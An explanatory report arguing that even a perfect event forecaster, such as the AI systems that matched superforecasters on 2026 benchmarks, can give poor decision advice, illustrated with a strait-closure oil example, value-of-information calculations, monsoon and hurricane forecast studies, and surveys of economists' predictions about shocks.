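# Why a perfect forecaster of events can still give poor advice on decisions

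## What an event forecaster knows and what a decision needs

Forecasting means estimating how likely future events are. Its modern, scored form dates to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' checkable predictions and waiting to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Most experts did badly. Tetlock later found a small group of people who did well, and called them superforecasters. In 2026 AI systems roughly matched them, so how much an accurate forecaster helps a decision maker is now a practical question.

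Suppose an adviser knows for certain that a sea strait will close to shipping next month. Much of the country's oil arrives through it, and the energy minister asks what to do. The minister could release oil from the national reserve, subsidise fuel, ration it, buy from suppliers on other routes, or wait. The adviser can warn against planning for an open strait. But knowing that the strait will close isn't enough to work out how far fuel prices will rise, whether releasing reserves would hold them down, or whether a subsidy would keep people driving and run down fuel stocks sooner. A colleague who was less sure about the strait but understood oil markets better might be more useful.

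The adviser has an event forecast, which is the probability that a stated, checkable event will happen by a stated date, such as an 80% chance that the strait will close to commercial ships before 1 March. "Tensions in the region will rise" is not an event forecast, because nobody could settle afterwards whether it came true.

Because event forecasts can be checked, forecasters can be scored. The obvious thing to check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless for a decision. The website A Smart Bear describes a region where it rains on 110 days of the year. A meteorologist there who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

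The usual remedy is the Brier score, which also reflects how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The stock-picker in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* scores 0.218, not much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

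### Three grades of forecaster

A little algebra helps to separate several things that people might mean by a "perfect" or "superhuman" forecaster. Let p be the best probability anyone could reach on a question, given everything knowable today, and let f be the probability the forecaster actually gives. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The squared term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even then. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who answers 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who answers 90% can expect 0.25.

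A perfect event forecaster, in the full sense, knows every outcome. It always answers 100% or 0% and is always right, so both terms of its Brier score are 0. A more modest ideal is a forecaster that always gives the best attainable probability, p. It still can't foresee every outcome, because some depend on things nobody can know in advance, so its Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. The least demanding standard is a forecaster that only beats the best humans, and its errors could still be large.

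How much AI can improve on human forecasters is disputed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander leans the other way, at about 70 to 30, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Even he expects a modest improvement, which would be useful but far from omniscience. Suppose skilled forecasters have brought a prediction market (a site where people bet on events, so that the price works as a probability) to 50%, and the event then happens. From rough analogies with chess and earlier advances in forecasting, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given the event a probability between 54% and 62%.

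The adviser in the strait case knows the outcome for certain and still can't work out what the minister should do. No real system will reach certainty on questions of this kind, but certainty is the right case to consider because if it isn't enough to settle the minister's decision, a somewhat better estimate won't be either.

### The parts of a decision

A decision under uncertainty has four ingredients, and an event forecast supplies one of them.

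| Part of the decision | In the strait case | Does an event forecast supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Release reserves, subsidise, ration, buy elsewhere, wait | No |
| Uncertain events | Whether the strait closes, and when | Yes |
| Effects | What each option would change once the strait is closed | No |
| Goals | How much cheap fuel now matters against full tanks in winter | No |

In this report, the effect of an event or action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For example, the effect of releasing fuel reserves is the gap between the price of fuel after the release and the price the country would otherwise have paid, not the price after the release alone.

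Decision theorists usually put the parts together as a sum. If nothing the minister does can affect whether the strait closes, the expected value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ p(s) Σₒ r(o | a, s) u(o)

where s runs over the possible events (strait open, strait closed), o runs over the possible results, r(o | a, s) is the chance of a result if the minister takes option a in situation s, and u(o) is how good that result would be. The minister should pick the option with the highest V. A perfect event forecast sets p(closed) to 1 and p(open) to 0, so half of the sum drops out. What remains is Σₒ r(o | a, closed) u(o), and the minister still has to find every r and every u in it.

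Sometimes that is trivial, as when someone who knows it will rain decides to take an umbrella. Bets are an even clearer case, because a prediction market contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the market's rules settle the effect of buying one before anyone trades. Better probabilities then turn into money more or less directly. Astral Codex Ten relays one startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Such a story is evidence of how well the AI estimates p in the formula, but hardly of how well it estimates r, because the contract had already fixed r.

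Philanthropic decisions are harder to turn into forecasting questions. For the same July 2026 essay, Alexander asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He made the question checkable by asking for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording.

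A donor can learn from the three forecasters, who agree closely, that success is unlikely, but the donor also needs to know how much a gift would change the chance of success. A forecast of 7% with the project would be equally correct whether the chance without it were 1% or 6.9%. If it were 1%, the project might be one of the best bargains in public health, but if it were 6.9%, the money should probably go elsewhere.

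Forecasters know about this problem. Robert de Neufville, who has been working with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome on its own, and that they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. He is hopeful that AI will help, since it can answer detailed follow-up questions faster and more cheaply than any panel of human forecasters. The FutureSearch system gave reasons for its 7%, including the large number of cold viruses and the low appeal of daily nasal sprays. Reasons like these supply some of what a decision needs beyond the probability, but nobody scores them.

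### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that forecasts events. There are two public comparisons between such systems and the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, which more often call for judgment about one-off events. In July 2026 the Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis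 of equal accuracy. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values that high give no reason to reject equal accuracy, but they don't prove it, and the Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Its earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had projected parity for late 2026.

The benchmark reports scores on a scale that *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford reported in the autumn of 2026 that the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

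A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford offers a more intuitive equivalent, a forecaster who gives a 68.9% probability to every event that goes on to happen and 31.1% to every event that does not. The best humans and the best machines perform equally well, but their score is closer to that of coin-flipping than to that of a perfect forecaster. Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about how much of the remaining gap is error that a better forecaster could remove and how much is uncertainty that nobody can, and the question is still open.

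The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same months. Typical questions in Metaculus's analysis of the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a public share offering by mid-March. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer round. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than 90% of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. They have kept some edge as individuals, and four of the ten finished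 the summer round ahead of every bot.

The main dispute is over ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024, and that the AI systems may do little more than repeat the market prices they are given. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 entries, including the superforecasters' median, demonstrably beat the market price supplied with the question. The Institute has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

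It hardly matters to the minister who wins, because both contests test predictions of whether events will happen. A system that beat every human at both would have shown only that it can supply the second row of the table.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a perfect forecaster of events can still give poor advice rests on four premises.

1. A forecast helps only by improving a choice, and which choice is best depends on what the event will lead to.
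2. People often judge that step badly, even when they know the event.
3. Event forecasts do not settle the effects of actions.
4. A good record on events is weak evidence of skill on effects.

The conclusion is that such a forecaster can give poor advice, though the umbrella example shows that it often won't. Each premise could be false even if the others are true, so each is tested separately below.

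The premise about choices is nearly true by definition. If the minister would release the reserves whether or not the strait closed, knowing for certain whether it will close is worth nothing to that decision. Harford points to a different benefit of forecasting. A good planning exercise gets experts and decision makers thinking together about possible futures, which helps them even if nobody uses the numbers. But that benefit comes from making the forecast, so a minister who buys a probability from a machine for $8 does not get it. The remaining questions are how much a perfect forecast is worth when it does change the choice, and how much of that worth depends on knowing the effects.

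People's judgment matters because the forecaster could supply the event and the minister's own economists could work out the rest. If experts who learn of a shock (an unexpected change from outside the system, such as a jump in the oil price) can reliably work out what follows, it doesn't matter that the forecaster predicts only events. The argument therefore depends on the premise that experts can't reliably do this, and evidence on economists and traders who already knew the event could prove it wrong.

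The premise about effects is a point of logic, and it would hold even for an omniscient forecaster. Imagine two countries where exactly the same events happen. The strait closes, the minister releases the reserves, and petrol costs 2.10 a litre in June. Without the release, petrol would have cost 2.60 in the first country but still 2.10 in the second, where the minister has used up the reserves without lowering the price. A forecaster who knew every event in both futures would give identical answers about them, yet the release was a good idea in the first country and a waste in the second. The countries differ only in what would have happened without the release, which no list of actual events includes. One could object that the consequences of a choice are events too, so a good enough forecaster could predict them under each option. The report discusses this objection later.

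A system's strong record of forecasting elections and interest rates is some evidence that it could advise a minister on reserves, since research skill and good reasoning help with both jobs. In his Astral Codex Ten essay about room at the top, Alexander expects that a forecaster far better than today's would also be better at crafting policy. But the record covers only the questions that went into it, and according to Astral Codex Ten these are mostly simple ones, such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. Nobody has a comparable record for advice on what to do. As of November 2026, it was still an open problem whether forecasting success carries over even to questions of the form "if A happens, will B?" (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

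## How much a perfect forecast is worth

Few decisions are as simple as that of a minister who would release the reserves whatever happened to the strait. For most decisions, decision theorists have a standard way to calculate how much it is worth to learn something before choosing. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the mathematics in the 1960s in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who is always right, in other words a perfect event forecaster, and asked how much a decision maker should pay for a consultation.

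### The price of a clairvoyant

Let v(a, s) be the expected payoff from option a if the event turns out to be s. This is the inner sum in the earlier formula for V(a), so it already contains whatever the decision maker believes about effects. Someone who chooses without information has to pick one option and live with it in every case. Someone who hears s first can pick the best option for each case. The value of perfect information is the difference between their expected payoffs:

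VPI = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) v(a, s)

The difference can't be negative, because a person who hears s can still take the option they would have taken anyway. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the difference as an upper bound on what any survey or investigation into the uncertain events could be worth, so an imperfect forecaster can't be worth more either.

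Usually several things are uncertain at once and the clairvoyant can see only one of them. Suppose s is whether the strait closes and t is how the economy would react if it did. Knowing s alone is worth

Σₛ p(s) maxₐ Σₜ p(t | s) v(a, s, t) − maxₐ Σₛ Σₜ p(s, t) v(a, s, t)

The decision maker now chooses after hearing s but still has to average over t.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The work is equally likely to cost the company anything from nothing to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything up to $2 million. With no further information, the company should bid $1.25 million, which gives it a three-in-eight chance of winning and an expected profit of about $281,000. If it learns the lowest rival bid, it can bid just under it whenever that bid is above $500,000, its own average cost, and its expected profit doubles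 to about $562,000. Learning its own costs exactly, without the rival's bid, would add only about $10,000. A forecaster who could foresee rival bids would therefore be worth up to about $281,000 to this company, even without knowing anything about construction.

### The strait with numbers in it

The energy minister is in a worse position. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the strait will close and an independent 0.2 probability that the economy is fragile enough to react severely to a closure. If both are true, the country loses $10 billion. Otherwise it loses nothing. Stockpiling oil in advance costs $3 billion and prevents the loss completely.

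With no information, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8. That is much less than 3, so the minister shouldn't stockpile.

Now the minister consults a forecaster who knows for certain whether the strait will close. If it stays open, there is nothing to guard against. If it closes, the expected loss from doing nothing rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 3 that stockpiling would cost. The minister does nothing in either case, so the forecast is worth 0.

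A different expert knows nothing about the strait but knows exactly how the economy would react to a closure. If the reaction would be mild, the minister does nothing. If it would be severe, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the minister pays 3 to stockpile. The reaction would be severe a fifth of the time, so the expected cost falls to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A minister who hears from both experts stockpiles only when the strait will close and the reaction will be severe. This has a probability of 0.08, so the expected cost is 0.08 × 3 = 0.24.

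| What the minister knows before choosing | Best policy | Expected cost | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never stockpile | 0.80 | |
| Whether the strait will close | Never stockpile | 0.80 | 0 |
| Whether the reaction would be severe | Stockpile if severe | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both | Stockpile if the strait closes and the reaction would be severe | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The two experts together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. The closure forecast is worth 0.36 to a minister who already knows how the economy would react, because the minister can then avoid the expense of stockpiling when the economy is fragile but the strait stays open.

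The numbers used so far are unfavourable to the forecaster, so it is fair to vary the chance of a severe reaction. Once the minister knows that the strait will close, stockpiling is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.3. At 0.2 or 0.3, the closure forecast is worth nothing. At 0.5 it is worth 0.8. At 0.75 or above it is worth 1.8, because a minister without it would spend 3 on the stockpile every time, while a minister with it would spend 3 only in the 40% of cases where the strait closes. The forecast is perfect in all of these cases, but its value ranges from nothing to more than half the cost of the stockpile, depending on the chance of a severe reaction, which the forecaster doesn't know.

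### How a free and accurate forecast can do harm

So far the minister has had the right probabilities, so a free forecast could at worst be useless. The statistician David Blackwell proved a much more general version of this. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951), he called one source of information "more informative" than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can attain any pattern of losses attainable with the second. He showed that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second source by randomly scrambling the first source's reports. He also proved the converse for problems with only two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953), he gave a new proof that the two conditions are equivalent more generally, without requiring the sources to have a finite number of possible reports.

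Having no forecast is like having one scrambled until it carries no information, so free information can't hurt a lone decision maker who uses it correctly. This doesn't always hold for groups, because news that everyone hears can leave everyone worse off.

Under the theorem, a perfect closure forecast ranks above every other report about the closure alone, because anyone who has the forecast could produce the others by scrambling it. It doesn't rank above a report on how the economy would react, because scrambling can't turn either into the other. Which of the two is more useful depends on the decision. The report on the economy is more useful to the minister choosing between paying 3 and doing nothing.

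The other condition, "correctly", is easy to break. Suppose the minister relies on an adviser who puts the chance of a severe reaction at 0.5, when the true chance is 0.2. Before any news arrives, the adviser calculates that doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2. That is less than 3, so the adviser recommends doing nothing, which is the right advice. The true expected loss from doing nothing is 0.8.

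The perfect forecaster then joins the team. When the forecaster predicts that the strait will close, the adviser expects a loss of 5 and recommends stockpiling for 3. Closures happen 40% of the time, so the true expected cost is now 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is 0.4 more than without the forecast, even though the forecast is free and never wrong. The adviser has no way of noticing this, and estimates that the forecast lowers the expected cost from 2 to 1.2. The adviser would therefore have been willing to pay up to 0.8 for it.

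This doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, which guarantees that the forecast adds new policies while leaving the old ones available. The adviser could still follow the policy of never stockpiling, at a true expected cost of 0.8. Instead, because of a mistaken belief about the economy, the adviser chooses a new policy, stockpiling whenever the strait is about to close, which has a true cost of 1.2. The adviser already held that belief, but it did no harm until the forecast made the choice depend on it. Traders who received real news a day early have also lost money trading on it.

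A country with this adviser would do better to learn more about its economy before paying for news about the strait. Correcting the 0.5 to 0.2 would remove the harm, even if nobody knew for certain how the economy would react.

### When an event forecast is enough

The adviser's mistake is harmful partly because stockpiling is expensive. If stockpiling cost 0.5 instead of 3, it would be worthwhile after news of a closure whenever the chance of a severe reaction was above 5%. A minister who puts that chance at 20% and an adviser who puts it at 50% would then make the same choices. Without a forecast, both would stockpile every time, at a cost of 0.5. With a forecast, both would stockpile only before a closure, at an expected cost of 0.2, so the forecast would save 0.3 whichever of them was in charge.

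So the first premise of the argument holds, but it supports the conclusion less strongly than it first seems to. The best choice depends on the event's effects, but a rough idea of them is often enough. When a precaution is easy and the possible loss is large, as with carrying an umbrella, people who disagree widely about the effects can still agree on how to act on a forecast.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two decisions about rain to persuade economists to take prediction more seriously. One policymaker sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Another faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs a forecast of rain, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes it.

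They put the difference in a formula. Let y be the outcome (rain), let x be the action, and let π(x, y) be the payoff. The effect on the payoff of doing a little more of x is

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y)(∂y/∂x)

The first term is what the action achieves directly, given the outcome. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so the policymaker needs a prediction of y to calculate this term. The second term is how much the action changes the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome affects the payoff. Umbrellas don't affect the rain, so the second term is zero for the first policymaker, who needs only a prediction. A rain dance has no direct effect on the payoff, so the first term is zero for the second policymaker, who needs to know whether the dance causes rain. Knowing for certain that it will rain the day after the dance wouldn't answer that question, since it might have rained anyway.

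Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the policymaker knows the function π. That is reasonable for umbrellas, but it is precisely what the minister lacks. With that assumption spelled out, an event forecast is enough when three conditions hold:

- the action doesn't change the event;
- the payoff depends on the event;
- the decision maker knows the payoff from each option once the event has happened or failed to happen.

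| Decision | Action leaves the event alone? | Payoff depends on the event? | Decision maker knows the payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella under dark clouds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain dance in a drought | That is the question | Yes | Yes |
| Bid for the building contract | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Oil stockpile costing 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Well enough |
| Oil stockpile costing 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

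The kind of precaution someone is considering helps show whether the first condition holds. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) calls anything that reduces the damage from a bad event "insurance" and anything that makes the event less likely "protection". Its example of insurance is the fire plan for Notre-Dame in Paris, which relied on training exercises and a rapid response because the old roof was so hard to make safe. Fire-resistant building materials would be protection. A good forecast of when a fire will break out helps a lot in deciding when to have fire engines waiting. It helps much less in choosing materials, because that also requires knowing how much each material would lower the risk.

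Shops often come close to meeting all the conditions. A fashion company has to order clothes a season or more before it knows what customers will want, and Agrawal and colleagues report that Burberry threw away $36 million worth of stock in 2018. The size of the order has little effect on whether people like the colour, and the company knows what it earns on each coat it sells and loses on each one it doesn't. So a perfect demand forecast would tell it almost everything it needs to decide how many coats to order. Agrawal and colleagues expect good predictions to have their main effect in places like this, where organisations have followed fixed rules, such as always ordering a bit too much, because they had no basis for deciding case by case.

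Surgery is a harder case, and Kleinberg and colleagues use it as their main illustration. Replacing a worn hip or knee costs about $15,000 and brings months of pain and disability before the patient benefits, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies within the year. The researchers studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, who had such an operation in 2010. They trained a statistical model on two thirds of the patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of the patients died in that period, but the death rate was 43.5% among the 1% whom the model rated most at risk.

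Turning a decision into a pure prediction problem takes work, as two of the researchers' choices show. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them, in which case the action would have changed the event being predicted. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk of death might have had the most to gain from a new joint, which would have contradicted the assumption about payoffs. They found no sign of this, since physiotherapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain didn't differ significantly with the predicted risk of death.

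They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible people with an average risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also delay joint replacements for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Better predictions can reduce this trade-off, but whether the reallocation is worthwhile still depends on how one weighs a futile operation against a delayed one.

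### What farmers and emergency managers did with good forecasts

The umbrella case matters only if people often meet the three conditions outside textbooks and act on good forecasts. Weather is a good test, because planting cotton or evacuating a town doesn't change it.

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, an Indian state that gets about 80% of its rain from the summer monsoon. Farmers there have to decide what and how much to plant before they know when the rains will start. An early start means a longer growing season. Using district records from 1997 to 2022, the researchers estimate that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%.

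In May 2022 the team offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers in another 50 villages could get insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 villages served as a control group. About 1,240 households took part. A climate research institute in Potsdam, Germany, issued the forecast about 40 days ahead. Its method had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years, including each of the last ten. For 2022 it predicted a start between 11 and 19 June, close to the usual date, and the monsoon came on schedule.

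Before sharing the forecast, the interviewers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across a calendar, putting more on the dates when the monsoon seemed more likely to arrive. They needed to know what farmers already expected, because a forecast of an average arrival date was good news to those who expected a late monsoon and bad news to those who expected an early one.

On average, the forecast moved farmers' beliefs 26% closer to the true date. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon invested 0.31 standard deviations more in their farms than similar farmers in the control villages, on an index of land, crops and spending. Those who had expected an early one seem to have cut back by 0.08, though that estimate is too noisy to rule out no change (p = 0.256). Farmers whose expectations had been about right changed nothing, as the theory predicts for people whose best choice stays the same.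 J-PAL, a network of development economists, reports in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, its summary of an earlier draft, that farmers who had expected a late monsoon cultivated 21% more land and those who had expected an early one cultivated 22% less.

Farmers in the forecast villages also ended up somewhat better off. Their households ate 7% more food per person, by value, and their overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Burlig and colleagues note that this is more than four times the benefit that one of them, Gregory Lane, had found from emergency loans in Bangladesh. The food and welfare results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.048. They also come from a single season in which the forecast was right, which makes them suitable for estimating what a correct forecast is worth. In roughly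 one year in four, the method is off by more than a week, and a farmer who had planted extra cotton because of the forecast might well regret it.

The farmers benefited from the forecast because they already knew how to act on the date the rains would arrive. In the control villages, farmers who expected the rains early invested more than those who expected them late, without any advice. Years of farming had taught them, at least roughly, the r and u of the earlier formula, and they were missing only p.

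Even so, a correct forecast didn't reliably lead to a good result. Farmers who planted more because of the forecast harvested more but didn't earn clearly higher profits. The monsoon arrived on time, as forecast, but floods hit many of the villages a few weeks later, in early July, and the forecast covered only the monsoon's arrival. When the researchers excluded farmers affected by the floods, output and profits were much more in line with the changes in planting.

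Hurricane forecasts provide a larger test, with much more money at stake but no random assignment. Molina and Rudik (2024, *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*) studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each hurricane, they reconstructed the wind speeds that official forecasters had expected in each county one to three days before landfall, and compared them with the actual wind speeds.

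Officials acted on the forecasts. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection, such as evacuations, temporary levees and generators, than counties with a forecast of weaker winds. Among counties with similar actual wind and rain, those where forecasters had underestimated the wind by 10 metres per second suffered about $220 million more damage and needed $20 million more for recovery. Because the comparison accounts for the storm itself, the extra damage suggests that preparations made a difference.

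In 2007 Congress ordered a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4% a year before then, and they have since shrunk by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvements have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. That is several times the roughly $250 million the programme spent on research and operations between 2009 and 2019. The estimate may be off because federal records don't date the protective spending, so some of it may have come after landfall, and some counties probably under-report damage. But these errors would have to be enormous to bring the benefit below the programme's budget. Molina and Rudik also cite work by Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine, who found that halving the errors in everyday temperature forecasts would save thousands of lives a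 year.

A forecast produces this money only when people know how to respond to it. An accurate wind speed is valuable to a county that knows which roads flood, which hospitals need generators and how long an evacuation takes. American counties have learned much of this from earlier storms, and Telangana's farmers can learn from a new monsoon every year. An energy minister may never have seen this strait close, and the few past closures or oil crises happened in different economies under different policies. The minister can't learn the effects from experience and will have to ask people whose job is to work them out.

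## What economists predict when they are told the shock

Working out the effects of an oil shock is mostly the job of economists. The argument assumes that even experts often misjudge the effects of an event they know about. To test this, researchers have to remove all doubt about the event, so that any mistake must come from predicting its effects. They can describe an imaginary shock to people and ask what would follow, or take a real forecast that went wrong and rerun it with the information the forecasters lacked.

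### Four imaginary shocks

In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2021; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2022), Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues described hypothetical shocks to about 1,500 experts and 6,500 American households. The main results come from the roughly 1,100 experts and 2,200 households who answered in 2019. Some of the experts had presented or discussed papers at leading macroeconomics conferences. Most took part through a worldwide survey of economic experts run by Germany's ifo Institute. More than half worked at universities, and many of the others worked at central banks, international institutions, commercial banks or companies.

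Each expert and household considered two of these four changes to the American economy:

- the price of oil is $30 a barrel higher for a year, because of production problems in the Middle East;
- the Federal Reserve raises its main interest rate by half a percentage point, from 2.5% to 3%;
- government spending grows 2.4 points faster than usual for a year, because of a new defence programme;
- income tax rates are one point higher for everyone for a year, which costs a typical household about $400.

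Some people got the opposite shock, such as a fall in the oil price, and the researchers reversed the signs of those answers before combining them with the rest.

Each person made two predictions of unemployment and inflation a year ahead, one without the shock and one with it. The difference between the two is the effect the person expects the shock to have. Someone who is pessimistic about the economy will predict high unemployment both times, so the pessimism cancels out. The wording also made clear that the shock was unexpected. In the interest rate scenario, for example, the Federal Reserve raised its rate without having changed its view of the economy. Otherwise people might have taken the rise as a sign that it expected more inflation.

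The table gives the percentage of each group who expected a fall, no change or a rise. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Shock | Outcome | Experts: fall / no change / rise | Households: fall / no change / rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher oil price | Inflation | 10 / 6 / 84 | 21 / 9 / 71 |
| | Unemployment | 19 / 16 / 65 | 25 / 14 / 62 |
| Higher interest rate | Inflation | 67 / 12 / 22 | 30 / 13 / 57 |
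| | Unemployment | 15 / 12 / 72 | 33 / 16 / 51 |
| More defence spending | Inflation | 7 / 13 / 80 | 29 / 16 / 55 |
| | Unemployment | 80 / 12 / 8 | 43 / 18 / 39 |
| Higher income taxes | Inflation | 68 / 14 / 18 | 33 / 16 / 51 |
| | Unemployment | 12 / 19 / 69 | 26 / 19 / 55 |

The experts share some knowledge. On every question, about two thirds or more of them chose the same direction, which was always the textbook one. Households often chose the opposite direction, and a majority expected higher interest rates to raise inflation.

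But a minister usually has only a few advisers. Going by the shares in the table, two of these experts picked at random would disagree slightly more than half the time about whether a jump in the oil price would raise unemployment, lower it or leave it unchanged. On interest rates, only 55% gave the full textbook answer, that a rise increases unemployment and reduces inflation. In the earlier stockpile example, the right choice depended on whether the chance of a severe reaction was above or below 0.3. Economists who disagree about the direction of an effect are unlikely to agree on a probability like that.

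Averaging makes the experts' predictions much more accurate. On average, the experts expected the rise in interest rates to lower inflation by 0.15 percentage points, while households expected it to raise inflation by 0.17. The experts expected the defence programme to cut unemployment by an average of 0.31 points. The households' average was close to zero because nearly as many of them predicted a rise as a fall. Andre and colleagues compared these averages with estimates from standard economic models and statistical studies of past shocks. The experts' averages were close to these estimates for interest rates, government spending and taxes. For oil, they had the right sign but were too small.

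The experts' agreement with the standard models is weaker evidence that their predictions are right than it seems, because they learned their economics from the same literature. In a later round of the survey, 88% of experts said they had drawn on their knowledge of economics, and 22% mentioned an economic model without any prompting. The averages therefore show that economists as a group can reproduce what their field believes about a shock, but not that the field is right. Andre and colleagues also say that their benchmarks aren't "correct" values.

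### Why the answers differ

That later round, in early 2021, included 375 experts and 2,126 households. People made predictions, described what they had been thinking about, and picked from a list of ways the shock might spread through the economy.

For the oil shock, 79% of experts thought of firms raising prices to cover their costs, and 57% thought of firms cutting jobs for the same reason. Fewer thought of households spending less because their money bought less (41%) or because people had lost their jobs (33%). For higher interest rates, 68% of experts thought of firms investing less, and 50% thought of households putting off spending. Households were more likely than experts to think of firms passing on the higher cost of borrowing to their customers, which would explain why so many households expected inflation to rise. Some economists think this does happen, though most consider it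 less important than the fall in spending.

People's predictions tended to follow from what they had thought of. For instance, experts who had thought of weaker demand predicted lower inflation and higher unemployment after a rise in interest rates. The items people picked accounted for 10% to 44% of the variation in experts' predictions, depending on the question, and 6% to 21% in households'.

To check whether people make a prediction first and find reasons for it afterwards, the researchers ran an experiment with another 1,521 households. Before predicting how an interest rate rise would affect inflation, some of them had to say how it would affect demand for firms' products. Their inflation predictions were 0.057 points lower than those of people who weren't asked the extra question. A similar question about firms' costs made no clear difference. So what comes to mind does affect the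 prediction, but the change was less than a fifth of the gap between the average household's prediction and the average expert's.

Experience also seems to shape people's predictions. People old enough to remember the oil crises of the 1970s thought more about firms' costs and expected an oil shock to raise inflation and unemployment more. People who had worked for a military supplier, or had a friend or relative who did, expected defence spending to raise employment more. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) later asked more than 10,000 households and 100 academic experts to explain a real surge in inflation. The households' explanations were again coarser than the experts' and focused more on supply than on demand.

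These results don't establish why experts disagree. The experiment included only households, so Andre and colleagues can only suggest that economists differ because of their training or specialty. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. In the first round, the median expert finished the whole survey in five minutes, and some of the 19% who expected higher oil prices to reduce unemployment might have changed their minds with more time. The question about interest rates also left people to assume how long the rise would last. On the other hand, the survey gave everyone the same few facts about each shock. Economists would have far more to disagree about if a strait really closed, including how long the closure would last and what other governments would do.

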